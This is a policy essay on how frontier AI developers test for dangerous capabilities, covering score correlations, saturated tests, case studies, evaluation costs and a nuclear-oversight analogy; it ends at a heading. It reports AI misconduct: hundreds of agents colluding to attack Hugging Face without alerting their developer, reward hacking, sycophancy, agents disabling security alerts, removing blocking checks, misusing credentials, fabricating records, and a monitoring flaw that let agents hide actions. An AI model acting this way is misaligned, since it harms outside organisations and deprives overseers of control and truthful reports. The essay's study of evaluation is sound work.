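If models that do well at mathematics and coding also do well at everything else, a developer could follow one general score and skip most of the domain tests. There is some evidence that they do. The AI Security Institute found improvement in all the domains it tested, and its cyber doubling time is close to the one it calculated for METR's software tasks. It also cites work by METR in which time horizons grew in a similar way in mathematics, competitive programming and using a computer by sight.

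This shows that many abilities rise together over the years, but not that a general score can predict a jump in one domain. Two abilities that both improve with time will look closely related across several generations of models, even if neither is much help in telling which of this month's models is more dangerous.

A strong correlation would still be useful. Suppose that scores in a domain vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.3 and correlate at 0.9 with a general score. Predicting them from the general score would give a typical error of 0.3 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.13. In the earlier example with 200 expert-days, a company needed to spend about 15 of those days on a domain to get an error that low. The prediction would be more than accurate enough for manipulation, where the gap was 0.8. In biology, where the gap was 0.2, it would put the model on the wrong side of the threshold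 about 6% of the time.

But a developer can learn the correlation only by testing many models in the domain, and can rely on it only while new models resemble the old ones. The correlation can fail for persuasion, for example, where the AI Security Institute found that small open-source models specially trained to persuade could rival larger and more expensive ones.

The link is weakest for safeguards and propensities. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks, and found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. PropensityBench also found a very low correlation between ability and safe behaviour.

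Gray Swan's results on reward hacking are harder to interpret. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. This could be because of how the two companies train their models, or because their models are more capable and can complete more tasks without cheating.

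Even estimates of general ability vary with the test. In the institute's 2025 report, open-source models were about four months behind closed ones on a general index but up to eight months behind on METR's longer tasks. The institute suggests that some developers may have tuned their models for the popular benchmarks. A developer that used the general index to estimate cyber ability would probably have overrated models tuned this way.

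The common-factor objection is therefore strong for some domains and weak for others. Where past tests show that a domain's scores are closely linked to the general score, as they may for cyber and software engineering, a developer could test that domain less often and use the general score in between. The developer still needs separate readings for manipulation and loss of control, where special training and a model's own tendencies matter more.

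### When tests become too easy or change

A series of readings is useful only while the test can distinguish between models. The longest task in the AI Security Institute's main cyber set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often that the institute could no longer identify the longest task they could handle.

It continued the series by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but newer models benefit more from extra tokens. The test therefore understates newer models' abilities more than older models', and the measured trend is probably slower than the real one.

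The institute is building harder tests, but switching to them can make trends harder to measure. If a developer replaces its test halfway through eight quarterly readings and can't convert the old scores to the new scale, the standard error of the slope doubles, from about 0.62σ to 1.26σ. The developer can avoid most of this loss of precision by running both tests on several of the same models. Gray Swan, for instance, has released a second version of one of its benchmarks, and the old and new scores will form a single series only if enough models are tested on both versions.

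Scores can also rise because the test questions have leaked into the training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. If a developer's staff write both the tests and the training data, they have to keep the two apart, or the apparent trend may only show that models have memorised the answers.

When a domain is far from its danger threshold, a test is more likely to be too hard than too easy. If every model scores close to zero on a full simulated attack, the developer can't tell how fast models are improving until they start to succeed, and by then the threshold may be near. The AI Security Institute divides its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, from tasks a non-expert could do to tasks that need ten years' experience. It also splits self-replication into stages, and found in 2025 that models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy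 themselves onto new machines and stay there. In a domain far from its threshold, a developer would learn more about the trend from a few easy tasks of this kind than from a realistic test of the final danger.

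## Would minimum coverage have caught past surprises?

AI developers can be surprised in two ways. A model may improve abruptly in a listed domain, as models did in cyber in early 2026. Minimum coverage can catch that if the test is sensitive enough and is run soon enough. A danger may also be missing from the list, in which case testers who stick to the listed domains will find it only by luck.

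The three cases below, from 2025 and 2026, all involve OpenAI, which has published more than most developers about what went wrong. The relevant questions in each case are whether the company listed the domain, how deeply it tested that domain, and whether a fixed light test would have revealed the problem.

| Case | Did OpenAI list it for testing? | How deeply did OpenAI test it? | Would a fixed light test have shown it? |
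|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update, April 2025 | No | General behaviour tests, user trials and informal expert checks, none aimed at sycophancy | Probably |
| Persuasion, from April 2025 | Not in its Preparedness Framework; the EU Code and Google list manipulation | No guaranteed measurement | Perhaps, but a reliable test needs human participants |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cyber, yes; cooperation between agents, no | Heavily in cyber | No, if it tested one agent at a time |

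### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

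According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A small group of ordinary users also tried the update and seemed to like it. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include their work.

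A light test would probably have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages from users with bad plans or unfounded suspicions, and counted how often each version endorsed them. If the share had risen from 10% to 20%, a test with 200 messages per version would have shown a statistically significant difference about four times in five. It might have understated the problem, because isolated messages leave out ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which OpenAI found sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

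But a minimum limited to the Code's four risks might not have included this test. Flattery that emerges from training isn't clearly the "strategic distortion" that the Code calls harmful manipulation. A provider that thought of the risk could have added it to its list because of the possible damage to mental health. Threshold-driven testing would have done no better. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer watching for a jump in general ability would have had no reason to look more closely.

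A bad test score might not have stopped the launch either. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. At the time, it used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and, at least as importantly, promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

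### Persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated persuasion risk on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update, the company removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

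Evidence of how persuasive AI had become then came from outside the companies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

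In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings than the control chat did.

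| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind.

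In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence that a developer could have measured a worrying ability in a domain that OpenAI had stopped tracking. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the experiments compare AI with people and not with earlier models. They can't show when AI overtook expert persuaders. A developer would have had a better idea of when that happened if it had repeated even a small version of the experiment with each flagship model.

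It is less clear that an automated test would have been enough. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when they limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A developer could therefore have a model talk to simulated users and count its claims. But 13 averages are little evidence to base a test on, and the test could miss a dangerous model that makes few claims and persuades people through flattery or emotional pressure.

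A test with human participants would be more reliable and could be smaller than the original. About 500 conversations with each of two models would usually be enough to detect a 4.6-point difference between them, by a rough calculation from the study's margin of error. That is much more work than running a set of questions but much less than an uplift trial in biology.

OpenAI could reply that finding the ability doesn't prove it belongs in a framework for severe harm. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new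 donations four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Minimum coverage would probably have revealed the ability, but OpenAI would still have had to judge how dangerous it was.

### Agents that worked together

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had listed cyber as a risk domain from the start and tested it heavily, so minimum coverage would have added little.

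In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she was surprised by how many agents had acted together. She was a member of the independent team that investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research. The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found ways to communicate, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Some gave up the chance to complete their own task to help the others. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. In the well-known cases six months earlier, single agents had cheated on single tasks.

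Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that agents often recognised that hacking real companies was unrelated to their assignment. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that actually alerted it.

An ordinary cyber test measures whether one agent can find and exploit a weakness, not whether it will join in when hundreds of other agents are breaking the rules. That propensity may appear only in a group, so a developer could test agents one at a time thousands of times without seeing it. A requirement to test for loss of control would have helped only if somebody had thought to test several agents together.

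Bova and colleagues had already named collusion between agents as a concern in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had relevant evidence before the attack. Following up on that evidence might have done more good than another round of fixed tests.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, quotes the company as saying the incident sharpened its focus on "multi-agent alignment". OpenAI's fixed tests now check whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests are best at catching failures that have happened before, so this one should be easier to catch a second time.

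### Dangers that no framework covers

At least some people already knew about each of these dangers. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, had once tracked persuasion, and could have read about collusion. But each danger was either never on the list of things the company had to test before release or was later taken off it, so it matters a great deal how a risk gets onto such a list.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how little companies promise to do about this. Researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing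 practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on identifying previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for emerging ones, but no company committed to a process for finding them. Meta did better on monitoring after release. It described workshops and regular exercises to identify new threats. It also said it might add entirely new risk domains, but only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which is a late stage to add them.

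The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a dedicated effort to find and add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. SaferAI didn't find an equivalent commitment in the later version.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for example, published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but SaferAI gave no credit for work outside the frameworks. SaferAI also assessed versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks that have since been replaced. Scoring required judgement, though a few harsh decisions are unlikely to explain near-zero scores for almost every company. The review supports the claim that outsiders can't count on companies to look for unlisted dangers, but it doesn't show that companies never look.

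*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and offers an explanation for which risks companies leave out. In Maynard's account, a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if it can measure the risk, the harm is severe, outsiders can audit the work, and addressing the risk wouldn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. A risk that doesn't meet these conditions may become an "orphan", even if it matters to society.

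Maynard's main example is persuasion. After April 2025, OpenAI had no published thresholds for it and no responses fixed in advance. Harmful manipulation then appeared in the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and he attributes its return to regulators' growing influence over which risks are listed.

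His account of the law's influence is convincing, but his claim about the danger is harder to check because OpenAI's framework no longer guaranteed the measurements that could have shown whether persuasion was becoming more dangerous. Google put manipulation in its own framework, so companies can apply the filters and reach different conclusions. The filters are useful because a company that tried to test for every harm anyone had described would have little time for the most severe ones. But filters like OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable also mean that the least understood dangers get the least testing.

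Sycophancy fits his argument at least as well as persuasion does. It rarely causes the sudden, large-scale harm that frameworks are designed to address, and users may give sycophantic answers better ratings.

### Open-ended testing

OpenAI came closest to catching the sycophantic update through open-ended testing. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model, without a fixed set of questions, to see whether anything seems wrong. These testers noticed a problem that every automated test had missed. They said the model felt slightly off, although they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy as such.

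A fixed test measures only what its designers thought to look for. In open-ended testing, people or AI systems follow up on whatever looks odd. The EU Code requires some open-ended testing alongside conventional tests. The drawback is that this kind of testing often produces a suspicion first, which someone then has to investigate. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against good scores and satisfied users.

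AI systems can make the search take much less work. Business Standard describes a paper from November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks innocent by itself. Anthropic has one AI system play the user and adapt to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can go differently each time. The model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

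This would have been a better way to look for sycophancy than a list of isolated messages. But somebody still has to define what counts as an inappropriate response, and the AI systems that grade such conversations make mistakes. Anthropic warns that a grader may pass an answer containing harmful information because the answer also includes a safety warning.

In December 2026, OpenAI described how it combines three ways of measuring whether models behave as intended. One is to run fixed tests for known failures on each generation of models, which makes comparisons easy. The main weakness of these tests is that a model may realise it is being tested and behave differently. Contrary to what many people would expect, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores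 still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while they do real work inside the company, which can reveal failures that nobody wrote a test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this as a reason to disable security alerts. But monitoring depends on what people happen to ask for, so a rare failure may take a long time to appear. OpenAI's researchers also use models differently from most customers.

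The most open-ended of the three methods uses "auditor agents", AI systems that OpenAI gives a large amount of computing power to search for bad behaviour. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, observes how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When a finding reveals a gap in the fixed tests, staff confirm the finding and write a new test.

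This lets developers extend the list before an accident forces them to, but the published evidence is still thin. OpenAI has given examples but hasn't reported how often auditors succeed, how many of their findings were new, or how much computing power they used. The examples are mostly new instances of familiar misbehaviour, such as ignoring permissions and misleading users. An auditor also has to recognise a failure to report it. If neither its instructions nor its training treat flattery as a problem, it could fail to report sycophancy.

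Finding a failure also doesn't show how common it is. An auditing agent that tries thousands of unusual situations may find one in which a model misbehaves, even if users would almost never encounter it. Developers need fixed tests or monitoring to estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Counting the cases where nothing happened

This section includes these three cases because each involved a surprise, so they can't show how often minimum coverage would be useful. Suppose developers run light tests on 50 models in four domains. Four of the models have crossed a threshold in one domain each, and the tests catch two of the crossings. The two misses become famous, and someone who studied only those would conclude that light tests don't work, although they caught half of the crossings.

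Choosing cases only from untested domains creates the opposite error. A test for sycophancy looks essential because OpenAI didn't run one and sycophancy then caused trouble. But OpenAI also had no launch test for many other kinds of bad behaviour that never caused a public incident. A fair count would include those, along with every light test that found nothing, every false alarm and every problem that was discovered later. No developer has published such a record across all of its risk domains.

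Anthropic's review of its own evaluations gives part of the answer for cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the review, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had reached the real systems of outside organisations, or about one in 47,000 runs. If the rate were the same everywhere, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of showing at least one incident, and a developer would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance.

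The same behaviour can be almost absent under one set of conditions and common under another. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment that had live internet access. In the OpenAI incident, more than half of the agents joined the attack once they could communicate. These differences are another reason to vary a test instead of repeating it.

A test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate under those conditions could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher under other conditions. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now states that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

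A list of known surprises also leaves out any that nobody has noticed. The sycophantic update was obvious within days because so many people used it. Cotra warns that future groups of agents could conceal their actions better than those in July did. Well-known cases are therefore likely to come from domains where problems become visible quickly, and those domains need regular checks least.

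## What does minimum coverage cost?

A rule requiring a test in every risk domain could cost a developer a few thousand dollars a year if it accepts light tests, or a few million if it requires deep assessments. Light tests mostly use computing power, which a company can buy at short notice, but deep assessments mostly use specialists' time, which often can't be bought that quickly.

### The price of a light test

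The best public cost figures come from tests of ordinary skills. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, in each of which an AI agent worked through one task, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that testing one agent on seven of these benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees to model providers. Costs vary widely, though. On one set of 50 coding tasks, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, and the most expensive run of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web research, cost $2,829. Part of the variation comes from the scaffold, the software that manages an agent's tools and memory. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites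 a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

Two estimates show how much the cost depends on the choice of test. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act for medical patients, puts the cost of 141 runs of Claude Opus 5 at about $770. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction finance, puts the cost of 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at about $57. A *BABA-Bench* run costs about 19 times as much. One reason is that *BABA-Bench* used the model's highest reasoning setting, while the *CFAgentBench* estimate leaves out the text a model produces while reasoning.

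None of these tests covers weapons or hacking, and long cyber tasks can be more expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber trend tests. A run that used the whole allowance would cost about $14 at the price CFAgentBench implies for Opus 4.8. A hundred such tasks, attempted ten times each, would cost about $14,000.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that total benchmarking costs are rising even though computing is getting cheaper, because developers want better models, which are larger and reason at greater length. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, the average price has stayed roughly constant, but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a related test with images cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.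 Developers need many such passes while building a model.

Fees to model providers are only part of the cost. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for running benchmarks, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. A test of dangerous abilities also needs suitable questions, a secure place to run, and someone who can tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability.

### The price of a deep assessment

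The EU's Code of Practice suggests allowing at least 20 business days per assessment for most risks and methods. A developer with four domains and five releases a year would have 20 assessments to do, or 400 team-days at 20 days each. One team would need more than a year and a half to do them in turn. Four teams in parallel could finish in five 20-day periods, but the company would still pay for 400 team-days.

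The Code allows less work than this, but it also calls for independent evaluators to test each risk unless an exception applies. If the evaluators took as long as the company's own teams, the total would rise to 800 team-days.

Twenty days is far too short for the most demanding methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes the largest public randomised uplift trial of novices doing laboratory work that could also serve a weapons programme. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a way of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and independent adjudicators judged the results.

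In the group with language models, 5.2% of people completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant. Only about four people in the first group and five in the second finished, so the main result can't rule out a substantial effect. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would require roughly 320 people in each group.

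The results also came out about half a year after the experiment and covered models from mid-2025. A developer couldn't wait that long before each release, and a trial of an older model can't show that a newer one is safe.

A study without laboratory work is easier to run but still uses many specialists. To test one model, GPT-4, in one domain, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024. Participants completed tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat, half with only the internet and half with GPT-4 as well. Average accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10 higher for the experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for the students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

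Assessments of loss of control can take even more work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly pursue their own aims, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. They would also examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

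If all six work full time, the project will take about 500 person-days to cover one set of questions in one domain. Repeating this for four domains and five releases a year would take about 10,000 person-days, or about 45 people working full time. This is a poor estimate of what one release needs, because Apollo will examine training and internal use as well as finished models. But it shows how a duty to test everything deeply could quickly become impossible to meet.

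A much smaller project can still be valuable. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its agents. That is 32 person-days if both worked every weekday. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. However, they were testing a safeguard, not measuring how close a model was to a threshold.

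### The two bills compared

The next table prices a year of testing for the developer with four domains and five releases. It assumes a team of three people, each costing $1,500 a day. Both figures are invented, so the last three rows show only the rough scale. The light-test prices, which leave out staff time, are Ndzomga's figures for a median run of the coding benchmark and the most expensive run of GAIA.

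| What the developer tests | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests of every domain and release, at the coding benchmark's price | 20 runs of a benchmark | $3,260 |
| Light tests of every domain and release, at GAIA's highest price | 20 runs of a benchmark | $56,580 |
| Deep assessments of every domain for one release | 80 team-days | $360,000 |
| Deep assessments of every domain and release | 400 team-days | $1.8 million |
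| The same, with outside evaluators taking equally long | 800 team-days | $3.6 million |

Even if the developer repeated the expensive light tests ten times, they would cost less than a third as much as 400 team-days. Cost is therefore a weak objection to minimum coverage with light tests, at least for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. It is a much stronger objection to minimum coverage with deep assessments.

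### Experts and release dates

A large developer could afford $3.6 million more easily than it could find enough evaluators. If ten companies each needed outside assessments in four domains for five releases a year, at 20 days per assessment, they would need 4,000 team-days a year, or about 18 full-time teams. The same few organisations already do this work repeatedly. For example, METR and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and both signed up for OpenAI's embedded assessments in November 2026.

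In the earlier example with 200 expert-days, a large minimum in every domain made mistakes more likely by taking days from the domain nearest its threshold. The same can happen across the industry. If a rule requires cyber specialists to confirm that ten weak models can't break into hardened networks, they have less time to test the one model that might. Light tests avoid most of this loss of expert time, as long as they don't produce many false alarms for experts to investigate.

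Deep assessments can also delay releases. At 20 business days per domain, a single team testing the four domains in turn would need 16 weeks per release. A developer with five releases a year has only about ten weeks between them, so the team would fall further behind with each new model. Even four teams working in parallel would sometimes be too slow. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, dates OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 18 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 to 11 December, only 17 weekdays later.

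Testers can shorten the delay by starting before a model is finished. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. But results from an early version may not apply to the finished model, so testers have to repeat some of the work at the end. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Light tests hardly affect the schedule, because Kapoor and colleagues' software can finish them within hours by running them on hundreds of machines at once.

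### Small developers

A deep assessment costs a small company as much as a large one. At the table's rates, a developer with one release a year and $5 million in revenue would spend about 7% of that revenue on 80 team-days, compared with about 0.007% for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. A small company is also less likely to employ a virologist or to attract an outside evaluator that could work with OpenAI instead.

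Many small developers fall outside the strictest rules because they use too little computing power to train their models. The cost of testing is a greater problem for companies just above the cut-off, and for universities and independent researchers who want to check a developer's results. Ndzomga describes the leaderboard's $40,000 bill as the kind of cost that keeps small laboratories out. Researchers respond to such costs by running fewer repetitions, which makes their results less reliable.

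A light minimum is far easier for a small developer to afford. At the median price, the developer could test an agent on several benchmarks for less than the assumed daily cost of one specialist.

### When a pass means little

A light test can do harm if people treat a pass as clearance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and its test would detect a crossing one time in four. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 1.5%. Reporting "tested, no concern" would greatly overstate how much the developer had learned.

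Such a test could even be worse than no test. Suppose that without a light test, monitoring after release would catch half of all crossings. The light test catches a quarter of them. If staff then relax and monitoring catches less than a third of the rest, the developer will find fewer crossings in total than with no test. Whether a light test helps therefore depends partly on how people behave after a model passes it.

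Low scores can also come from faulty testing software. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a scaffold can fail without any visible error, making a model look less able than it is. In a risk domain, such a fault could hide a dangerous capability. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identifies three errors in Kapoor and colleagues' own leaderboard, which its maintainers then reproduced and disclosed. It warns that other testing systems are built the same way, with software that changes every few weeks and wrong results that often look as plausible as right ones. On another benchmark, correcting the grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

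Deep but narrow assessments carry a similar risk. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI's outside assessors have limited access and that OpenAI can choose which staff some of them speak to. The blog thezvi adds that METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI later said METR had assessed its models, many people would assume METR had looked at much more than that one run.

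A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* makes the same complaint about a team of six at Anthropic. He argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that reports rarely mention what nobody had time to review. This is one person's opinion, but evaluators can address the problem with little effort by publishing what they didn't test and how large a danger their tests could have missed. They can also decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did for Claude Opus 4.6.

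### Ways to bring down the cost

Shared test suites mainly save preparation time. Kapoor and colleagues' software cut the time needed to set up a benchmark from weeks to hours, and other developers can use it instead of building their own. Each developer still has to pay for the test runs and find the prompts and tools that bring out its model's full ability. A fault in a shared suite can also mislead every developer who uses it.

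Automation can make the runs cheaper too. EarlyEval aims to save money by predicting whether an agent will succeed before it finishes a task. Ndzomga proposes using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail reveal little about which agents are better. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents reliably. Even when the scaffold changes, the best methods rank about 90% of pairs correctly.

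But a capability threshold depends on a model's absolute ability, not its rank against other models, and absolute scores are much harder to predict from a small set of tasks. The method is also least suitable for domains that look far from a threshold, where most models may fail most tasks. One science benchmark had only four of its 65 tasks in the middle range, too few for the method to work. Ndzomga recommends running the full test when a benchmark is new, when developers want to check for drift, and when models make a major advance.

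These methods save money on tests that were already fairly cheap. Automating expert judgement would save far more, but AI systems aren't yet reliable enough. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work was often overconfident, wrong or missing key details. Automation can reduce how much experts have to read, but someone still has to check its output.

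Reusing earlier assessments saves expert time. The Frontier Model Forum says that a comparison with a model already judged safe enough to release is usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. The EU exemption relies on a similar comparison. If three of the five releases in the example qualified in every domain, the deep work would fall from 400 team-days to 160. The developer would still have to run light tests and deep assessments of its most capable models.

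Third parties and governments can take over some of the work. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and three private organisations tested its models as a further layer of validation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* likewise describes outside tests of GPT-5 as a supplement to the company's own. Outside tests that repeat or extend a company's work make the results more trustworthy but raise the total cost.

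Outside testing still requires money and work from the developer. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will accept no payment for its six-week project, but OpenAI will provide the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI also has to approve the visiting staff and review the report before publication. Researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. A small developer might struggle to offer this access even if the evaluators worked for free.

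A government institute could do more for small developers by paying for the evaluators and running the same tests on many companies' models. The public would then bear much of the cost, and companies would have less influence over the results. But the institute would have to hire from the same small group of specialists, and training enough new ones would take years.

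## How can minimum coverage and threshold triggers be combined?

Deep assessments take too many resources to run in every risk domain, so a developer can run light tests everywhere and call in experts only when a result or event warrants it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen nuclear power plants in much the same way since April 2000. Its record includes a serious fault that regular inspections missed for years.

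### Baseline inspections at every reactor

Under the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, every plant gets a baseline set of inspections, however good its record. They cover safety equipment, emergency planning, radiation protection and security. At least two inspectors work permanently at each plant. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) puts the baseline at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, down from about 2,165 when the process began.

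Further inspections depend on inspectors' findings and on performance indicators that plant operators report, such as unplanned changes in power, failures of safety systems and leaks of cooling water. The NRC rates each result green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious. A plant with only green ratings receives only the baseline inspections. Worse ratings lead to supplemental inspections, which become more demanding as problems grow or multiply. The NRC can also order an unsafe plant to shut down.

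### The hole at Davis-Besse

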